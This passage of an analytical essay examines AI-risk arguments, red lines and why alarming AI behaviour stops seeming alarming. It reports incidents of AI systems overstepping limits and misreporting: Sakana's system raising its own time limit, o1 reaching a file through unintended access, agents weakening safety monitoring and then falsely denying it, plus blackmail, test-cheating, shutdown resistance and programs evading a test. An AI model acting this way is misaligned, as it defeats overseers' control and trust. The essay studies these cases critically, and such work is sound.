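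The blogger then asked on Twitter for a specific prediction of catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. This is only weak evidence that no such prediction exists. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, most of the blogger's followers were on the same side of the debate, and the criteria for what would count were strict.

The replies included some fair criticisms. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed treating models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP as a class that could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. It wanted outside audits of these models, and wanted developers to pause or withdraw any they couldn't prove "absolutely trustworthy". But Meta had already released Llama 2-70B for anyone to download, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took more than the 10^23 FLOP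 minimum.

The Future Society never predicted that such models would cause a disaster, so this wasn't a failed prediction. But anyone who proposes expensive rules for a model is judging that the risk justifies the expense, and may judge badly. Someone who thinks The Future Society set its threshold much too low has a reason to examine its next one more closely.

Another reply said the protest group StopAI had claimed on its website that every model above 10^23 FLOP risked causing sudden extinction. StopAI had supposedly demanded that developers delete all such models, and later removed the claim. The blogger couldn't confirm this but found it plausible, and called it the most straightforward case of crying wolf, though from the fringe of the movement. People also mentioned OpenAI's decision to delay releasing GPT-2 because it might be too dangerous, but the company was worried about misinformation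 and other misuse, not extinction.

Yudkowsky is harder to judge. He thinks AI could at any point start improving itself until nobody can stop it, but he has repeatedly refused to say when, so he can't be caught in a wrong forecast. People are entitled to be suspicious of a disaster that he can always postpone. In a comment under the philosopher Richard Chappell's *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), however, Yarrow Bouchard says that the leading thinker of the forum LessWrong, evidently meaning Yudkowsky, once made confident and mistaken predictions about when AGI would arrive, though Bouchard doesn't say what they were.

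The blogger concedes that it will be fair to accuse the movement of having cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared within ten years.

### Whether the theory can be tested

Barnett and colleagues think the lack of dates is part of a larger problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will give AI strange aims, and that a powerful enough AI will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues say that if this theory makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI, nobody can test it until it is too late. Millions of people use AI every day, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

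Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence of its aims, because its developers trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. They say this is possible, but that nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

The comparison with coworkers isn't quite fair, because we have long experience of them and very little of AI. A weak AI would probably act friendly whether or not it had dangerous aims, so friendly behaviour is only weak evidence about its aims. But Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour in support of their theory, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks. If blackmail is evidence of dangerous aims, then resisting the same temptation must be at least slight evidence against them.

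Barnett and colleagues also say that blackmail and cheating are human faults and so don't suggest an alien mind. One commenter replied that a superintelligent human would be dangerous too, simply because that person would want different things from the rest of us.

### Thorstad and Chappell on small probabilities

Someone could admit the evidence is thin and still say that even a small chance of extinction justifies caution. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to this kind of argument, which he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). In this gambit, a critic says that a dramatic claim about the future is implausible and lacks evidence. The defender offers no new evidence, but replies that we should surely give the claim a 1% chance, and that 1% is enough when so much is at stake.

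Thorstad answers that most dramatic claims deserve a probability far below 1%. As an example, he invents the claim that all future people will spend their lives bound and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he might well put its probability below 1 in 10^100. People could invent countless other claims, and since many of them can't be true together, most must have very low probabilities. Anyone who assigns 1% to a particular claim therefore has to argue for it. Assigning 1% repeatedly also makes the conclusion much less likely. If it depends on two independent claims and each has a 1% chance, the chance that both are true is 1 in 10,000.

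Thorstad mainly criticizes longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future should be among our highest priorities. One common argument for it assumes that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there for perhaps a billion years. You don't have to believe that to worry about a catastrophe in your own lifetime. But Thorstad also thinks the case for a significant near-term risk from AI needs better evidence, and he could ask the same of anyone who estimates a 2% risk from the next model.

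Chappell, one of the writers Thorstad quotes, replied that his point was about expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. Showing that something is unlikely doesn't show that you can ignore it. People insure their homes even though they don't expect them to burn down. Chappell also denied that the burden of proof was all on his side. He thought Thorstad's confidence that some futures have a negligible chance was also a strong claim, and he thinks anyone who wants to change another person's starting probabilities has to offer an argument.

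In January 2026 Chappell set out his case for taking AI risk seriously:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligent AI sooner or later, and there is at least a 1% chance that it will do so within five years.
2. We can't be confident that humanity would survive this for long.
3. Even if progress is gradual, people could lose control of their future little by little.
4. We shouldn't neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or disempowerment. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that we can't be confident of surviving is credible enough.
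5. So AI risk calls for urgent research and precautions.

A commenter called fergusq rejected the 1% figure. Most decades don't produce superintelligence, and fergusq thought that language models lacked the essential ability to notice what they can't do and learn it efficiently. Early progress can also be misleading. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, and nobody built a general-purpose electronic computer for another century.

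Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive during a decade in which AI is making surprising progress and a fair number of experts think it could come soon. Thorstad had asked for an argument for the 1% figure, and this is one. The growth in task length that 80,000 Hours reports also makes the figure look cautious, even if most of that growth came from enlarging and refining existing methods.

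The second premise is vaguer, because "can't be confident" could mean almost any level of risk. If superintelligence had a 1% chance of arriving and then a 10% chance of killing everyone, the overall risk would be 0.1%. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss would still be about eight million lives.

Bouchard objected that a 2% chance of superintelligence within ten years is unfalsifiable, because if the decade passed without it, people who had said 2%, 20% or even 60% could all still think they had been right. This is nearly true of the person who said 2%. But if you had given equal credence to a forecaster who said 60% and one who said 1 in 50,000, a decade without superintelligence should lower your credence in the first from 50% to 29%.

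Chappell doesn't say what the precautions should be. fergusq doubts that much research on the safety of superintelligence is possible before anyone knows how to build it, and thinks a ban on AI research would do more harm than good. A commenter on Alexander's essay pointed out that caution could also be dangerous. If the United States slowed its AI research, China might not, and people would go on dying of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. A risk of 1 in 1,000 might justify testing every large model before release but not ending their development.

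## Why alarming AI behaviour stops seeming alarming

Anyone who waits for something to go wrong before worrying about AI has to decide what would be bad enough to worry about. In his September 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes two incidents that sound bad enough, and tries to work out why they didn't frighten him.

### Sakana's time limit and OpenAI's broken test

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and its academic partners, does machine-learning research on its own. A language model proposes an idea, a coding assistant called Aider writes and runs the experiments, and the model writes up the results. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *The AI Scientist* that when some experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until someone stepped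 in.

Alexander writes in his essay that the system removed the limit, which is a slight overstatement. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the edit, which raised the limit from two hours to four. Mowshowitz was alarmed anyway. In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, he summed up what the system had gone after as "More compute, more storage, more copies of itself."

Jimmy Koppel, the only person Alexander could find who had looked into the incident in depth, was not impressed. Aider shows a language model an error message and asks for a fix. If the error is that the program ran out of time, changing the time limit is an obvious fix. Lu and colleagues' account supports this, since their software passed time-outs to Aider as errors to correct, and they had placed few restrictions on it. A reader who examined the published code also found no instruction to leave the limit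 alone, although the incident seems to have involved an earlier version.

Before releasing o1, OpenAI tested its hacking skills by asking it to get at a protected file, but the testers made a setup mistake that put the file out of reach. o1 found another weakness in their setup and reached the file using access it wasn't supposed to have. In the system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI called this "benign" and within the range of troubleshooting it expected. It added that the episode showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking".

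Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather power and resources. An AI built to cure cancer and an AI built to make paperclips would both do better with more computers, and neither could finish if someone switched it off. During a hacking test, o1 gathered resources in this way on a tiny scale. Alexander's own explanation is that the testers told an AI meant for hacking to hack, and forgot to tell it that their own systems were off limits.

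### Tests of intelligence that convinced nobody

Alexander thinks people have already been through this with tests of intelligence. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed accepting that a machine can think if it can pass for a person in conversation. By the mid-1960s ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, was fooling people. In the 1970s some scientists suggested chess as the test instead. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it did so by searching through huge numbers of moves, and few people thought it understood anything.

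In the 2010s the favoured test for AI was the Winograd schema, a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader knows that "it" means the trophy. One of OpenAI's GPT models solved these easily, and some scientists suspected that it had seen the answers in training. People then proposed art, poetry, new proofs and scientific discoveries as tests. By 2024 AI had managed all of them to some extent, but AlphaGeometry could prove only one narrow kind of theorem, and people dismissed AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes as mechanical.

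Alexander offers three explanations. Perhaps imitating intelligence without having it is easier than anyone expected. Perhaps people are too vain to credit a machine with intelligence. Or perhaps "intelligence" is a meaningless concept, because whatever produces it turns out to be search, statistics or pattern matching. He accepts all three. A single advance usually looks to him like a shallow trick, while the whole series looks more like people changing the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. On reflection, he leans towards the last explanation.

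The last one goes too far. A blogger replies in Rad Geek People's Daily's *What I'm Reading* that intelligence may be a complicated concept with fuzzy edges, whose parts don't each show what is distinctive about the whole, just as no single brick in a house is itself a house.

### From intelligence to danger

Alexander says that around 2010 it was easy to describe a dangerous AI. It would lie to its users to achieve its goals, do things its creators neither programmed nor wanted, edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test. By September 2024, AI had done some version of each. Chatbots made up facts, and Alexander says that a model "knows" at some level when it is doing this. Microsoft's Bing chatbot professed its love to a *New York Times* reporter and tried to break up his marriage. Sakana's system and o1 were later examples.

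None of this felt dangerous to him, and he concedes that each dull explanation may be correct. He agrees that ELIZA treating its first "patient" didn't show that scientists had solved intelligence, and that GPT-4 inventing journal references is no reason to live in fear of it. But he thinks people could keep dismissing alarming behaviour in this way. He imagines a future in which everyone knows that AIs sometimes try to escape from their computers, manipulate users and hide this from their programmers, but treats it all as one more problem for the cybersecurity staff.

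He calls this a "weird vision" that he can't quite rule out. He states the general rule behind it more firmly: "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it".

### Whether a dull cause makes a behaviour safer

The analogy has a weak point, because how a machine does something matters much less to whether it is dangerous than to whether it is intelligent. Many people think that playing chess by brute search doesn't count as intelligence, but a machine can do harm without a motive, just as a gas leak can kill someone.

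Dharna and colleagues describe an AI system that researchers trained to hold the plasma steady in a fusion reactor using the reactor's magnetic coils. It succeeded, partly by using coils intended for something else, which strained the machine so much that the physicists feared it would eventually break. They asked the researchers never to do it again. The system had used those coils because nobody had told it not to. In an older experiment, researchers deleted any self-copying program that copied itself faster than its parent did in an isolated test. The programs defeated this safeguard by evolving to stop copying during the test and copy faster outside it, though they had no notion of deceiving anyone.

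An explanation is still useful because it helps you predict what will happen next. If Koppel is right, a limit that the coding assistant couldn't edit would have solved Sakana's problem. But he has also given a reason to expect the same behaviour wherever someone asks an AI to get past an obstacle, which is a large part of what people now use AI for.

Reassurance based on AI's limited abilities can also go out of date. Alexander pointed out in 2024 that o1 could pass some high-school hacking challenges but not college ones. Nineteen months later, Anthropic decided that one of its models was too good at hacking for a general release.

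Critics reply that even if such behaviour matters, people read far too much into it. In a discussion of *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* on the forum The Motte, one commenter complained that "instrumental convergence" has two meanings. It can mean doing something obviously useful for the task at hand, as Sakana's system did. It can also suggest that this habit will grow into a secret plan to take over the world for one fixed goal, and the commenter didn't think a decade of progress in machine learning had been heading that way. Someone else was tired of writers taking one thing an AI had done and extrapolating it "ten billion times".

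For the Sakana incident, this objection is largely right. A coding assistant built to fix errors would probably have extended the time limit whether or not later AIs will seek power, so the incident is barely evidence either way. A defender of Mowshowitz on the same forum expected the first AIs that try to take over the world to be bad at it, and hoped that people would stop building them after a couple of worldwide hunts for a rogue AI. Alexander's essay gives a reason to doubt they would, since by then people might see such hunts as routine.

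Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a more careful criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. People were thrilled when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". But researchers had picked out the best anecdotes without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted it.

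Summerfield and colleagues see the same weakness in work on AI. People often repeat the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. They seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In other experiments, researchers tell a model both to finish its task no matter what and to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. A model given conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way, and nobody would find that alarming. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

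The Sakana and o1 incidents are anecdotes too, but nobody designed those tests to tempt an AI into misbehaving. Nearly all of the 26 cases that Dharna and colleagues collected also surprised researchers who were working on something else. The complaint about contrived scenarios doesn't apply to such cases, but they don't show how often AI systems behave this way, because nobody collects the runs in which nothing odd happened.

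### The milestones since 2024

Alexander wrote that nobody had given a modern language model a full Turing test, and that no one would care when one passed. Six months later, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported such a test. Each judge spent up to five minutes exchanging messages with a person and a program at once, then said which was human. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. They chose it only 36% of the time without that persona, and they chose ELIZA 23% of the time.

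The result of a Turing test depends on its rules. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) tested the older GPT-4 with no time limit, and it fooled only one participant. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finland, where the researchers expected the local language and culture to cause problems for their model. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

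As Alexander predicted, people have mostly concluded that the test measures something else. Jones and Bergen call it a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. Their transcripts support this, since judges mostly made small talk and seldom tested knowledge or reasoning. When judges did consider knowledge, not knowing something was one of the better signs that the other party was human.

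He also predicted that one of Sakana's products would soon narrowly pass a real publication threshold without convincing anyone. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes sending three papers by an improved AI Scientist to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. People had sound reasons to be unimpressed, even if vanity also played a part. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

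AI's results in mathematics are harder to explain away. In 2024 Alexander could say that hardly anyone was interested in the theorems AI proved. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with the help of AI, came the same month.

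Even so, Scott Aaronson wrote that November that he had almost forgotten one AI-assisted paper within days, though it would have been a top result of 2025. He had almost forgotten it because there were so many others, not because anyone had exposed it as a trick.

### Whether anyone is frightened

Some later events look much like what Alexander envisioned. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents involving its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported that these were the first under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases. The latest four involved financial, medical and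 government data, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI rated two of them "critical", but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

Four days later ABC News reported on two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, a word it had also used for o1 in 2024, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. People would once have called such behaviour a clear sign of danger, and it now appeared in a company's regular disclosures. Regular reporting doesn't prove complacency, though, as airlines routinely report minor incidents because they are worried about crashes.

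Other people were plainly not calm. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't find out until September. Information Age reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning a crackdown on AI. The Daily Beast's headline, *AI Goes Rogue in Terrifying New Incident*, shows that some journalists still found such behaviour frightening, or expected their readers to. The Australian government's reaction is more ambiguous, since it would also be angry about a human intruder, or about learning of a breach months late.

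Anthropic's treatment of Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence against the forecast, because the company had seen what a real AI could do and was worried enough to restrict its release. In April 2026 it cited a leap in hacking ability and gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Two months later, however, it released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards.

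The public hasn't relaxed either. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, which Our World in Data compared with four other surveys, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Alexander's vision of a world where nobody is scared was wrong about 2026. But the question was about future AI, and the poll didn't measure whether any particular incident had frightened people. Someone could worry about AI in general and still not be frightened by any new report, so his observation about individual incidents may hold.

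### Red lines fixed in advance

One way to address Alexander's problem with red lines is to write one down beforehand and promise to act when an AI crosses it. That makes it harder to change the standard later, but a badly worded line can demand action over something trivial. In 2010, "an AI edits its own code to get round a restriction" might have seemed a sensible red line. On a literal reading, Sakana's system crossed it by giving itself two more hours for an experiment. Halting AI development over that would have been absurd, and people would have taken the next red line less seriously.

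Defining the line by the harm an AI could do works better. If a model can help someone make a new biological weapon, it is dangerous even if its ability has a mundane explanation. Anthropic has thresholds of this kind. In November 2026 it judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher of its two biology thresholds, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns existing weapons. It kept selling that model, so crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily lead the company to withdraw a model.

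Mowshowitz agreed with the decision about Mythos 5.2, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* he doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. The tests could show a comfortable margin for one model, and the next could still exceed the limit. The last dose in Alexander's example of the patient poses the same problem.

Anthropic handled its threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress differently. The threshold applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. A rule like this lets a company act before the alarming thing happens, and so before anyone can explain it away. But the decision then depends on a forecast, which anyone who distrusts forecasts about AI, as Landau-Taylor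 does, can dispute. Anthropic also wrote the threshold and decided for itself when it had been met.
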